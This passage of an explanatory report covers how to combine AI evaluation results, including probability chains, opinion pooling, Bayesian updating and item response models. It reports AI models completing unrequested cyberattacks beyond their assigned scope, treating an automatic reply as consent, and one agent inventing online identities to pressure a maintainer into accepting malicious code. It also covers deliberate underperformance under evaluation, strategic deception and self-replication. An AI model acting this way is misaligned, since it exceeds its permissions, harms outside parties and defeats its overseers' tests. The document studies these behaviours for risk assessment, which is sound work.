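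Astra succeeded in all eleven runs on that network, which gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 76% for its success rate there. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution about applying the result elsewhere: no security team was there to respond, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI still described the results as minimum capabilities, not upper limits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

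The 29.2% is not a deployed rate either. AISI had switched off the relevant filters for blocking dangerous behaviour, and it notes that developers usually deploy frontier models with such filters on. Few users give a model a hacking assignment with tempting targets just outside its scope. AISI considers simulation awareness the test's main limitation, because Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were artificial.

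The figure is the rate of completed, unrequested attacks during a security test with one safeguard missing. It resembles Report E more than C or D, but E counts attempts, and completing an attack takes ability as well as inclination:

$$P(\text{completed}) = P(\text{attempted}) \times P(\text{completed} \mid \text{attempted}).$$

Because neither factor can exceed 1, Astra must have attempted an attack in at least 29.2% of runs and completed one in at least 29.2% of the runs where it tried. Sol's 6.3% could reflect fewer attempts, less skill or both. Skill probably accounts for some of the difference. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges in a suite of real-world offensive-security tasks, compared with 14% for Sol.

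Astra's behaviour also depended on the details of the situation. Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked permission before an attack. An automatic reply left the decision to the model, and Astra sometimes treated that as consent. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. In Voudouris and colleagues' terms, the two sets of instructions test the same propensity in different contexts, and each needs its own rate.

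OpenAI reports the opposite ranking from its own alignment evaluations, which show that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings could be correct, because a model can behave better in most situations and worse in one. Averaging them might suggest that the models hardly differ, and would hide the situation in which Astra is worse. After release, OpenAI expanded the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

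### When the weights are shares of real attempts

An average of C and D is valid if its weights are the proportions of real attempts made under each set of conditions. Suppose that 10% of attempts to use M for tasks like those in F meet C's conditions, with no safeguards, a custom harness and 50 million tokens. The other 90% are plain requests to the public product, as in D. By the law of total probability,

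$$P(\text{success}) = 0.10 \times 68\% + 0.90 \times 2\% = 8.6\%.$$

Out of 1,000 attempts, about 86 would succeed, and 68 of those would come from the 100 made under C's conditions. Someone planning how many incidents to prepare for could use the total of 86. It would not help with a policy about what M can do, because it changes whenever the mix of users changes.

The formula requires an estimate of $q$, the share of attempts that meet C's conditions, and this may be hard to get. The success rate in percentage points is $2 + 66q$, so it is about 3% if $q$ is 2% and about 22% if $q$ is 30%. Sampling error in C and D adds a standard error of only 0.7 points to the 8.6%, so evidence about who uses M, and how, would improve the forecast much more than additional test runs would.

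Each score must also hold for the people who meet those conditions. Reynolds makes this point about a similar formula, which combines a study of errors in legal drafts with a study of how many errors lawyers catch. If better systems make errors that are harder to spot, the average catch rate will be wrong for those systems. Attackers who remove M's safeguards may likewise choose harder targets than the tasks in F. If they succeed only 40% of the time, the overall rate drops to 5.8%.

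Weighting C and D by trust in the evaluators doesn't work here. Trust matters when two evaluators estimate the same quantity and one may be wrong, but C and D measure different quantities and could both be perfectly accurate. Trusting them equally and giving each half the weight produces 35%, and using that figure as a forecast requires the assumption that half of all attempts meet C's conditions. Inverse-variance weighting also requires an assumption about users. In the five-report average, C gets 0.8% of the weight, a share determined by test sizes and scores rather than by how people use the model.

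### Averaging as a hedge against safeguard failure

One could defend the 35% as a compromise, on the grounds that D's 2% is too optimistic because safeguards can fail, while C's 68% is too pessimistic because they usually work.

The reasoning is sound up to the choice of weights. A forecast that allows for safeguard failure needs the probability of that failure, and equal weights put it at 50%. None of the five reports supports that number or any other, because D's evaluator never tried to get round the safeguards. C's 68% is also the wrong score to use for what happens after a failure. Most users would still have no custom harness or 50-million-token budget, so the 42% from A and B is a better guess. With a 10% chance of failure, the expected success rate would be $0.10 \times 42\% + 0.90 \times 2\%$, or 6.0%.

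Even a well-founded average of this kind doesn't show whether safeguards fail independently or all at once. If they failed independently in one attempt out of ten, 1,000 attempts would produce about 60 successes, and nearly always between 45 and 75. If instead there were a 10% chance that a single published trick would disable them for everyone, there would be a 90% chance of about 20 successes and a 10% chance of about 420. The expected number is 60 in both cases, but 420 successes would overwhelm a response team prepared for 60.

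Using the average to apply the policy's threshold is self-defeating. C's score puts M over the threshold, so the policy requires stronger protections. Averaging C with D lowers the figure to 35%, so the policy no longer requires the protections, even though D's score is probably low largely because of them. If the developer then removed them, the product's success rate might rise to around 42%. The average would then be 55%, and the policy would require the protections again.

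## Joining results that measure different quantities

C's 68% and E's 1% shouldn't be averaged, but assessing the risk that M might hack on its own initiative requires both, because M would have to try and then succeed. Reynolds distinguishes three ways in which studies of different things can bear on one conclusion. In composition, the result of one study becomes an input to the next. In convergence, several studies bear on the same claim without using each other's results. In replacement, researchers measure the outcome directly, which makes the longer argument unnecessary.

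### An example of each

A break-in at a company suits composition because it happens in steps. The attacker gets into the network, takes control of it, and stays unnoticed long enough to do damage:

$$P(\text{breach}) = P(\text{access}) \times P(\text{control} \mid \text{access}) \times P(\text{unnoticed} \mid \text{access, control}).$$

AISI's Zero Energy tests measure the middle factor. Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the simulated network in all 12 runs, which gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 78% on its success rate. With the middle factor between 0.78 and 1, nearly all the uncertainty in the product comes from the other two factors, which AISI did not measure. AISI says that an attacker would still have to gain initial access and avoid or outpace any security team.

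Each step also has to start where the previous one ended. In the Zero Energy runs, a configuration error, which Help Net Security traces to a router, let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers. A study of initial access that ended with control of one outer computer would stop short of where those runs began, so nobody could multiply the two results until someone had measured the step in between. AISI plans to test two starting positions in the next version, one outside the network and one inside.

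*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) models a whole criminal campaign as a chain of quantities. The chain starts with the number of criminal groups and the number of attacks each attempts in a year. It then includes the probabilities of getting in through a targeted phishing email, installing working malware and reaching the goal, each conditional on the earlier steps. It ends with the damage from a successful attack.

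In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) looked for convergence across 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape its developer's control. Seven assessments concerned strategic deception, which they judged "weakly plausible". The two available studies of autonomous replication, a system's ability to copy itself to other computers, gave conflicting results, so they rated it only "speculative". None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting its result to hold outside the laboratory, and more studies in similar artificial settings would not change that. Uuk and colleagues stress that their plausibility ratings are not probabilities. They also didn't model how the properties would work together, so the ratings can't be multiplied to estimate the risk of losing control.

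AISI's test of unrequested supply-chain attacks replaces separate attempt and success rates with one direct measurement. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, which is how often it both attempted an attack and succeeded in that simulation. The result applies only to that setting. Because it doesn't separate inclination from skill, it is also a poor basis for predicting the results of a later model that is more skilled but no more inclined to attack.

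Reynolds illustrates replacement with a law firm that samples its own research requests and counts the errors left in finished memos. The firm learns how well its workflow performs without having to show that the underlying model is good at legal reasoning. A good result doesn't show that the developer's benchmark is valid, because the firm tested only one system and can't tell whether systems with higher benchmark scores make fewer errors.

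### From attempts to completed attacks

To estimate how often M would complete an unrequested attack during ordinary work, the obvious chain multiplies E's attempt rate by C's success rate:

$$1\% \times 68\% = 0.68\%.$$

This assumes that M succeeds as often when it acts unasked as when an evaluator tells it to hack. If it succeeded in only 20% of its own attempts, the answer would be 0.2%, and if it always succeeded, 1%. Its success rate could be lower than assumed because C's conditions are more generous than an office assistant's. Using the 42% from A and B would give 0.42%. The rate could also be higher, because M may attempt a break-in mainly when it notices an easy one.

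The product also has sampling error, nearly all of it from E. Three attempts in 300 sessions give a 95% interval for the attempt rate of about 0.2% to 2.9%. Even if the 68% were exactly right, the product would still range from about 0.1% to 2.0%, and further tests of M's hacking skill would barely narrow that range.

AISI's incident earlier this year shows why the success rate needs its own evidence. AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI describes the attempts as unsuccessful. Ten runs without a success are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, and 17 of the 19 catalogued actions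 came from a single model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the combined figures don't describe any particular model. Even so, a success rate from a practice server, where no maintainer reviews the code, would have been a poor substitute for evidence from these real attempts.

Report E's evaluator could avoid the problem by reading the transcripts of M's three attempts. If one attempt succeeded, the direct estimate is 1 in 300, or 0.33%. The 95% interval is wide, from about 0.01% to 1.8%, but the estimate doesn't depend on how M performs when asked.

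### When matched studies still fail to join

Multiplying a model's average attempt rate by its average success rate can give the wrong rate of completed attacks, even when both averages are accurate and cover the same sessions. Suppose half of M's work sessions offer an easy target, which M could break into 96% of the time, and half offer a hard one, which it could break into 40% of the time. Its average success rate is 68%. If M attempts hacking in 2% of the easy sessions and none of the hard ones, its overall attempt rate is 1%, and multiplying the averages predicts a completed attack in 0.68% of sessions. The actual rate is 0.96%. If M instead attempts hacking in 2% of the hard sessions and none of the easy ones, the prediction is the same but the actual rate is 0.40%.

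Reynolds gives the general formula for joining a benchmark result $B$ to a final outcome $Z$ through an intermediate outcome $D$:

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_{d} P(Z \mid D=d, B)\, P(D=d \mid B).$$

All these probabilities must concern the same target population. One study may supply $P(D \mid B)$, but the next typically supplies $P(Z \mid D)$ rather than the $P(Z \mid D, B)$ that the formula requires. Substituting $P(Z \mid D)$ is justified if $Z$ and $B$ are conditionally independent given $D$, meaning that once the intermediate outcome is known, the benchmark result gives no further information about the final one. Otherwise, the answer is right only if the errors happen to cancel in the sum.

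Joining the results in Reynolds's example of lawyers reviewing legal drafts can fail in this way even when the two studies cover the same systems and requests and match on every field of the form. Suppose the lawyers catch 90% of defects overall, but the high-scoring systems mostly leave out an important case, which is hard to notice, while the low-scoring ones mostly invent citations, which any reviewer catches.

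Some invented counts show how badly the chain can then fail. Suppose each system writes 100 drafts.

| System | Defective drafts | Caught in review | Left, as predicted from the 90% | Actually left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring | 40 | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| High-scoring | 10 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The lawyers caught 45 of 50 defects, so the 90% catch rate is correct. Yet the chain predicts that the high-scoring system will produce the better final work, when it actually produces the worse. To find this fault, an evaluator needs to know what makes review succeed, because comparing descriptions of the two studies won't reveal it. Fixing it requires separate catch rates for each system or type of defect.

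Something similar could happen in the break-in chain. A more capable model might get control more often by using methods that set off more or fewer alarms. A detection rate measured on attacks by weaker models would then be wrong for the more capable model.

A cruder error is to combine studies whose measurements don't connect at all. Reynolds imagines a model that answers 90% of legal questions correctly from supplied texts, and lawyers who catch 99% of the fabricated citations in an application's drafts. The product, 89%, is not the share of sound memos, because neither study tested whether the application finds the controlling cases. If it overlooks one in a fifth of requests, and the lawyers have no procedure for finding it, a fifth of the memos are defective. In a real example Reynolds cites, vendors advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on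 authoritative databases, but an independent evaluation later found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries for two of them. The form described earlier makes this kind of mismatch visible, because the outcome fields differ.

### Pooling judgments instead of scores

If evaluators can't join their scores, they can still compare the conclusions they draw from them. Even if their tests were very different, each can give a probability for the same carefully worded proposition, such as "an attacker with 50 million tokens per attempt could take control of this network with M".

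Statisticians call a rule for combining such probabilities an opinion pool. Suppose one evaluator says 0.2 and another 0.6. The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities,

$$p = \sum_i w_i p_i,$$

and with equal weights it gives 0.40. Genest, Weerahandi and Zidek, in *Aggregating opinions through logarithmic pooling*, cite a 1961 paper on it by Mervyn Stone. The logarithmic pool, which *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) attributes to Peter Hammond on the authority of Genest and Zidek's review *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986), averages the logarithms of the odds:

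$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_i w_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 become odds of 0.25 and 1.5. With equal weights, the pooled odds are their geometric mean, $\sqrt{0.25 \times 1.5} \approx 0.61$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.38.

The two pools nearly agree here but diverge when an evaluator is very confident. If the first evaluator had said 0.001 instead of 0.2, the linear pool would give 0.30 and the logarithmic pool 0.04. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that logarithmic pooling responds strongly when experts give an outcome a low probability, and suggests this may be why it typically does better than linear pooling on real-world data. This can be a drawback for dangerous capabilities. An evaluator who tried one plain prompt and saw the model fail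 might say 0.001 out of overconfidence, and an evaluator who says zero forces the logarithmic pool to zero, regardless of what other evaluators have seen the model do.

### What each pool preserves

Linear pooling preserves sums. Suppose an attack could succeed through a stolen password or a software flaw, but never both. One evaluator gives these routes probabilities of 0.19 and 0.01, and the other gives them 0.01 and 0.59, so the totals are again 0.2 and 0.6. Linear pooling gives 0.40 whether one pools the totals or pools each route and adds the results. Logarithmic pooling gives 0.38 if one pools the totals, but only 0.18 if one pools all three outcomes (password, flaw, no success), because each evaluator gives the other's more likely route a probability of 0.01. Their disagreement about the route more than halves the pooled probability, even though both consider a successful attack fairly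 plausible.

The logarithmic pool has a property called external Bayesianity, which means that evaluators can update on shared evidence before or after pooling and get the same answer, as long as the weights add up to one. For example, if both evaluators learn of a new test result that is three times as probable if the proposition is true as if it is false, they can revise their own probabilities and then pool them, or pool first and then revise the pooled probability. The linear pool does not have this property.

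| Calculation, with equal weights | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the totals, 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Pool each route, then add | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Update on the new result, then pool | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Pool, then update on the new result | 0.67 | 0.65 |

According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no pooling formula can both update consistently and stay consistent when the probabilities of separate routes are added up, unless it follows one expert and ignores the rest. The logarithmic pool updates consistently, which makes it a good fit for a single yes-or-no proposition, where there are no separate routes to add up. If the evaluators are forecasting several kinds of attack at once, the linear pool is easier to defend.

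Statisticians disagree about how much such properties should count. Lindley, Genest and Zidek objected that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief and needn't behave as one person's would. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) goes further and treats preserving sums as a fault. In its example, someone consults two professors about politics and, suspecting that many professors are eccentric, also asks each for the probability that Nixon was an extraterrestrial. A professor who takes that possibility seriously should lose all weight on the other questions, but in a linear pool with fixed weights, the answer doesn't change the professor's weight. Someone pooling evaluators' judgments could likewise ask a few questions with known answers and use the replies to set the weights.

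In practice, people often just take an average. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a system in which a language model plays a series of experts and gives one estimate as each. The researchers then take the arithmetic mean. The expert profiles cover many disciplines, but one model produces every estimate, so its misconceptions can affect them all. The researchers did compare the trends in its estimates with trends in estimates from human expert groups.

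### Updating on evidence and counting it twice

Neither pool can produce a probability higher than the highest one put in. This is a limitation when evaluators have found different evidence for the same proposition, because the combined evidence may justify more confidence than any one evaluator has. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* describes the alternative, in which a decision-maker starts with their own probability and treats the experts' reports as data.

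Bayes' rule does this with likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio $L$ of a piece of evidence is its probability if the proposition is true divided by its probability if the proposition is false. For two independent pieces of evidence,

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times L_1 \times L_2.$$

"Independent" here means conditionally independent: once we know whether the proposition is true, learning one result must not change the probability of the other. If the prior probability is 0.1, the prior odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds by likelihood ratios of 3 and 4 gives 12 to 9, a probability of 0.57.

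If two evaluators each started at 0.1 and each saw a different one of these results, they would end at 0.25 and 0.31. Either pool would then give about 0.28, which is less than the evidence supports. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* favors the logarithmic pool when experts are known to have distinct data, but that pool only averages their evidence when its weights add up to one. Recovering the 0.57 requires giving each evaluator's update full weight and counting the shared starting point once.

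Evaluators' ratios should not be multiplied at full weight when their evidence overlaps. Suppose the evaluator with the ratio of 3 looked at 40 of the model's runs, and the evaluator with the ratio of 4 looked at 100 runs that included those 40. The smaller report adds nothing once the larger one is known, and multiplying by both ratios would count the 40 runs twice. The correct calculation multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 4 alone, which gives odds of 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31. The error grows quickly as more reports repeat the same evidence. If three evaluators each reported a ratio of 4 based on one developer's published test, treating them as independent would give 0.88 instead of 0.31.

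For reports that overlap in part, the second ratio has to be recalculated given the first report:

$$L_{2 \mid 1} = \frac{P(\text{report 2} \mid \text{true, report 1})}{P(\text{report 2} \mid \text{false, report 1})}.$$

Few people could quantify that with confidence. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) calls Bayesian pooling natural but difficult to apply and, in general, computationally intractable. A workable compromise is to calculate the answer at both extremes, here 0.31 and 0.57, and check whether the decision would differ.

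Discussion between experts also makes their evidence overlap. Murray and colleagues had cybersecurity experts write down a probability, read one another's estimates, talk, and then revise. On one question, an expert moved from 40% to 55% in a group where two colleagues had started at 55% and 60%. The revised figure may well be better, but it now reflects the colleagues' reasons, so multiplying the three experts' updates would count those reasons several times. Averaging the revised estimates is safer, because an average doesn't become more extreme just because more experts share the same evidence.

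### Defending the step from score to probability

With this approach, a low score no longer automatically lowers the estimated probability that an attacker could complete the attack with an unprotected M. The filters keep the product's score low whether or not an attacker could do so, which makes Report D's 2% about equally likely in either case. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and it barely changes the probability.

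However, someone has to justify every ratio. Suppose an evaluator thinks that a score like C's 68% would have a probability of 0.8 if the attack were feasible and 0.2 if it were not. The ratio is 4, which raises a prior of 0.1 to 0.31. A critic who thinks practice tasks are much easier than real networks might put the second probability at 0.5. The ratio would then be 1.6 and the updated probability 0.15, even though both accept M's score.

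Murray and colleagues' pilot study shows how large such disagreements can be. Experts estimated the probability that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with a language model's help, assuming that a given task from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, was the hardest the model could solve. The five tasks had taken the fastest human team between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. The study told the experts to assume a 25% chance of success without any model. They estimated 30–35% with the models of the time, including OpenAI's o1, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

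The experts worked in two groups. One reasoned that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them greatly. The other replied that real malware development is messier than isolated puzzles and that few criminals know how to use such a model well. For the fourth task, which had taken humans about four hours, the first group's final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60%, and both of the second group's were 33%. The linear and logarithmic pools of all five estimates are both 48%, so the choice of pool hardly matters. Who takes part matters more, as it does with averages of scores. Two more experts at 33% would lower the linear pool to 44%.

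Only seven experts answered every question in this small exercise, and Murray and colleagues excluded two people who had misread it. Participants had 15 minutes per task, and some felt drawn to raise their estimates as the tasks got harder. Participants also asked what defences the target had, whether the model could solve the task once or consistently, and how many attempts it needed. The form didn't specify these details, so the experts had made different assumptions about them.

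Murray and colleagues conclude that more hacking puzzles would not settle the disagreement, because the experts differed over what the puzzles show. They recommend tests closer to the harm, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model. In Reynolds's terms, such tests would replace part of the experts' reasoning with a direct measurement.

The step is sometimes unnecessary. The policy on M sets its threshold at half the tasks in F, so C's score can be compared with it directly. If the policy had instead referred to the chance of a successful attack on a real company, someone would have to justify an estimate of that chance, and C's 68% could not be used as the estimate.

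## Latent scales and composite indices

Averaging C's 68%, D's 2% and E's 1% produces nothing useful, but researchers often combine scores from very different tests into one number, and some of them defend it well. Some use a latent scale, which is a single underlying ability that a statistical model infers from results on many tasks and models. Its supporters argue that the tests only look different, because this one ability accounts for most of the results. Others use a composite index, which is a number built from unlike measures using a chosen formula and weights. Its supporters don't claim that the measures share an underlying ability, and need to show only that the index serves a purpose.

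### The item response model

Latent scales come from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. The random-effects model treats differences between tests as unexplained scatter, whereas an item response model explains them by how hard each question is. In its two-parameter version, the probability that a test-taker passes an item (a question or task) is

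$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination, $a$, is how sharply that chance rises as ability passes the difficulty.

Suppose M has an ability of 1 and attempts a hacking task with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.5. Then $a(\theta-b)$ is 1.5, $e^{-1.5}$ is about 0.22, and M's chance of success is $1/1.22$, or 82%. On a task with difficulty 2 and the same discrimination, M's chance is 18%. If the easier task had a discrimination of only 0.3, M's chance would be 57%, because strong and weak models do almost equally well on such a task.

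### Linking separate tests

Nobody knows the difficulties of the tasks in advance, so a statistician has to estimate them from the same results as the models' abilities. This works across several tests only if the tests share models or tasks.

Suppose M passes 40% of one test and another model, N, passes 60% of a different one. N might be better, or its test might be easier. Results from an older model that took both tests can show which. Say it passes 50% of M's test and 80% of N's. For simplicity, assume all items within a test are equally difficult and have a discrimination of 1, so that $\theta - b$ is the logarithm of the odds of passing. The older model's log odds are 0 on M's test and 1.39 on N's, so N's test is 1.39 units easier. M is 0.41 units below the older model and N is 0.98 below it. M is therefore more able than N despite its lower percentage, and should pass about 73% of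 N's test. Shared tasks provide a link in the same way, because M's and N's results on them show how far apart the two models are.

Scores for M alone can't link the tests to a common scale. M might score 40%, 68% and 2% on three unrelated tests that no other model has taken. An ability of 0 fits these scores perfectly if the tests' difficulties are 0.41, −0.75 and 3.89, but an ability of 5 fits equally well if every difficulty is 5 units higher. There are only three scores to estimate four unknowns (M's ability and the three difficulties), or seven if the discriminations are unknown too. A statistician could set M's ability to zero by convention, but the result would only show which test was hardest for M, which is already clear from the percentages.

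### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts AI models on a latent scale by using whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they developed with funding from Google DeepMind. They model the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

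where $\sigma(x)$ is again $1/(1+e^{-x})$, $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is a slope that depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty.

Their data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to link the tests. They then estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by least squares, with a small penalty on extreme values.

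The fit can't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 1 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. Their predicted scores on a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3 would be 23% and 88%. The published index uses the same method with different units.

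Researchers can use the scale to compare models that never took the same tests, and to keep tracking progress after models reach the maximum score on any one benchmark. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. They also used the scale to estimate how quickly developers are reducing the computing power needed to reach a given capability, and to look for sudden accelerations in progress.

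The latent capability scale built by Ho and colleagues predicts some outside results well. They fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of METR's measured time horizon on about 60% of the models that had one, then tested it on the rest and report an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.85. When they used scores from individual benchmarks instead, the median $R^2$ was 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data.

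Ho and colleagues concede that no single number can fully describe what a model can do. Claude models do better than the scale predicts on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models tend to show the opposite pattern. Another Epoch analysis of nearly the same data found a second dimension, which its author named "Claudiness", that combines strong coding with poor vision and mathematics.

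Many of the scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models, so some apparent differences in capability may be due to the harnesses. The method also uses each benchmark's average instead of its individual questions, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence.

If M had taken enough of these benchmarks, its position on the scale could roughly predict its score on a test nobody had run. But the benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so a model unusually good at hacking would score higher than predicted, as Claude models did on coding. Report C measured hacking directly, so it should take precedence over any such prediction.

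### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Researchers can test whether one dimension is enough. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (August 2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, including two senior authors from AISI, collected responses from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. The benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones that look harmful, and tell the truth.

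The researchers fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave each language model eight abilities. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a smaller number of dimensions that could account for the correlations between those abilities. This step used the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They settled on three:

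| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC |

OR-Bench-Hard scores are reversed because the benchmark rewards answering harmless requests. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on it, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Truthfulness was almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01).

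Averaging the eight benchmarks into a single safety score would therefore be misleading. Five of the eight test refusal of harmful requests, so refusal gets most of the weight, and a developer can raise the average by making a model refuse more of everything. If a model gained 10 points on each of those five benchmarks and lost 20 on OR-Bench-Hard, its average would rise by almost 4 points, even though it had become much less useful to people with harmless questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

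The evidence against one factor is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. One version of the standard test for the number of factors supports only two, and the researchers say they can't cleanly decide between two and three. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks in the set scored by matching text strings, so their correlation may come partly from the scoring method. The benchmarks concern how models respond to requests, so the study doesn't show whether dangerous capabilities such as hacking and chemistry would fit on one scale.

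Results for individual questions can also reveal improbable patterns that averages hide, such as a model failing easy questions while passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. Checking for improbable patterns caught 90% of runs when the instruction applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, and 97% when it applied only if a trigger phrase appeared, with false alarms for 10% of normal models. When the instruction applied to every question, the check caught only 35%, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model with a higher score. Comparing the model's ability with an earlier estimate caught most of those runs.

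### Do tasks behave alike for every model and harness?

The item response model gives each task one difficulty for all test-takers. If some tasks are relatively hard for one developer's models and relatively easy for another's, two models with the same $\theta$ may have different abilities. Psychometricians check for this by matching test-takers on estimated ability and comparing their results on each item. They call any difference that remains "differential item functioning".

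Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, ran this check on 81 models' answers to HarmBench. They matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on a single refusal score, and 13 of the 398 items still showed a difference between developers. They then scored three kinds of item separately: direct harmful requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When they matched models on the score for an item's own kind, only one item showed a difference.

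Copyright items fit poorly with the others because whether a model can reproduce a song's lyrics depends mostly on what it memorised in training. Even without these items, a statistical model with separate dimensions for direct and embedded requests predicted held-out answers better than one with a single dimension.

Stewart and colleagues don't conclude that the developers' models behave alike once the items are separated. The separate scores come from the same items as the comparison, so they could hide a real difference between developers. The groups are also small, and models from one developer share training methods, so their results are not independent.

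Harnesses raise the same problem. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, add an ability for the harness, or scaffold, to the ability of the model:

$$P = \sigma(\theta_{\text{model}} + \theta_{\text{harness}} - \beta_{\text{task}}),$$

where $\beta$ is the task's difficulty. This lets them link four coding leaderboards. Few complete pairs of model and harness appear on more than one leaderboard, but individual models and harnesses do. The formula can also predict results for a new pair, as long as the data include both halves of it.

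The formula assumes that a harness adds the same amount to every model's log odds. In the bridging experiment, C's harness and budget raised M from 41% to 67%, or by 1.07 log-odds units if the tasks are equally difficult. A model that scored 10% under A's conditions should then score about 24% under C's. Such a prediction can fail. In ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra, changing the harness added 3.7 units at max reasoning effort and 5.4 at low effort, if the scores are treated as success rates, so the gain wasn't constant even for one model.

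Checking the assumption properly requires running every model with every harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) splits the variation in such an experiment into parts due to the model, the harness, their interaction and differences between repeated runs. The interaction for a model-harness pair is its average score minus the score expected from the separate model and harness effects. Here is an invented example.

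| | Standard harness | Custom harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 42% | 68% | 55% |
| N | 50% | 55% | 52.5% |
| Average | 46% | 61.5% | 53.75% |

M is 1.25 points above the overall average and the custom harness is 7.75 points above it, so the predicted score for M in the custom harness is 62.75%. The actual score is 68%, so the interaction is 5.25 points. M scores higher than N in the custom harness but lower in the other. A formula that adds one ability value per model to one value per harness cannot reproduce that reversal, because it ranks the models the same way in every harness.

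Evidence from real models is mixed on how much harnesses matter. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites swings of nearly 48 points for a single model on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) finds that the spread between models is 5.2 times the spread between harnesses, but its statistical model has no interaction term, so it can't detect a harness that suits some models and not others.

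Small experiments can mislead in either direction. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test of three models with four harnesses, using 15 customer-service tasks for each model-harness pair. One model's score varied by 27 points between harnesses, a difference of only four tasks, and rerunning another pair unchanged moved its score by 13 points.

*Harness-Bench* (2026) is much larger, with ten models, seven harnesses and 274 tasks. With a pass mark of 0.8, better models varied less between harnesses (a correlation of −0.73). When only full credit counted as a pass, that pattern disappeared (+0.16). Whether strong models are less sensitive to the harness therefore depends on how a pass is defined.

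Public leaderboards rarely allow a test of this kind. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) attributes about a third of the variance in its data to task difficulty and a quarter to differences between benchmarks. It can estimate the effect of harnesses only weakly, because most harnesses appear in just one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell a good harness from an easy benchmark.

### Theories of capability

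The same results can also lead to different estimates of ability, depending on what the evaluator thinks an ability is. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in their conference paper *Position* that every evaluation assumes a theory of capability and that most evaluators never state theirs.

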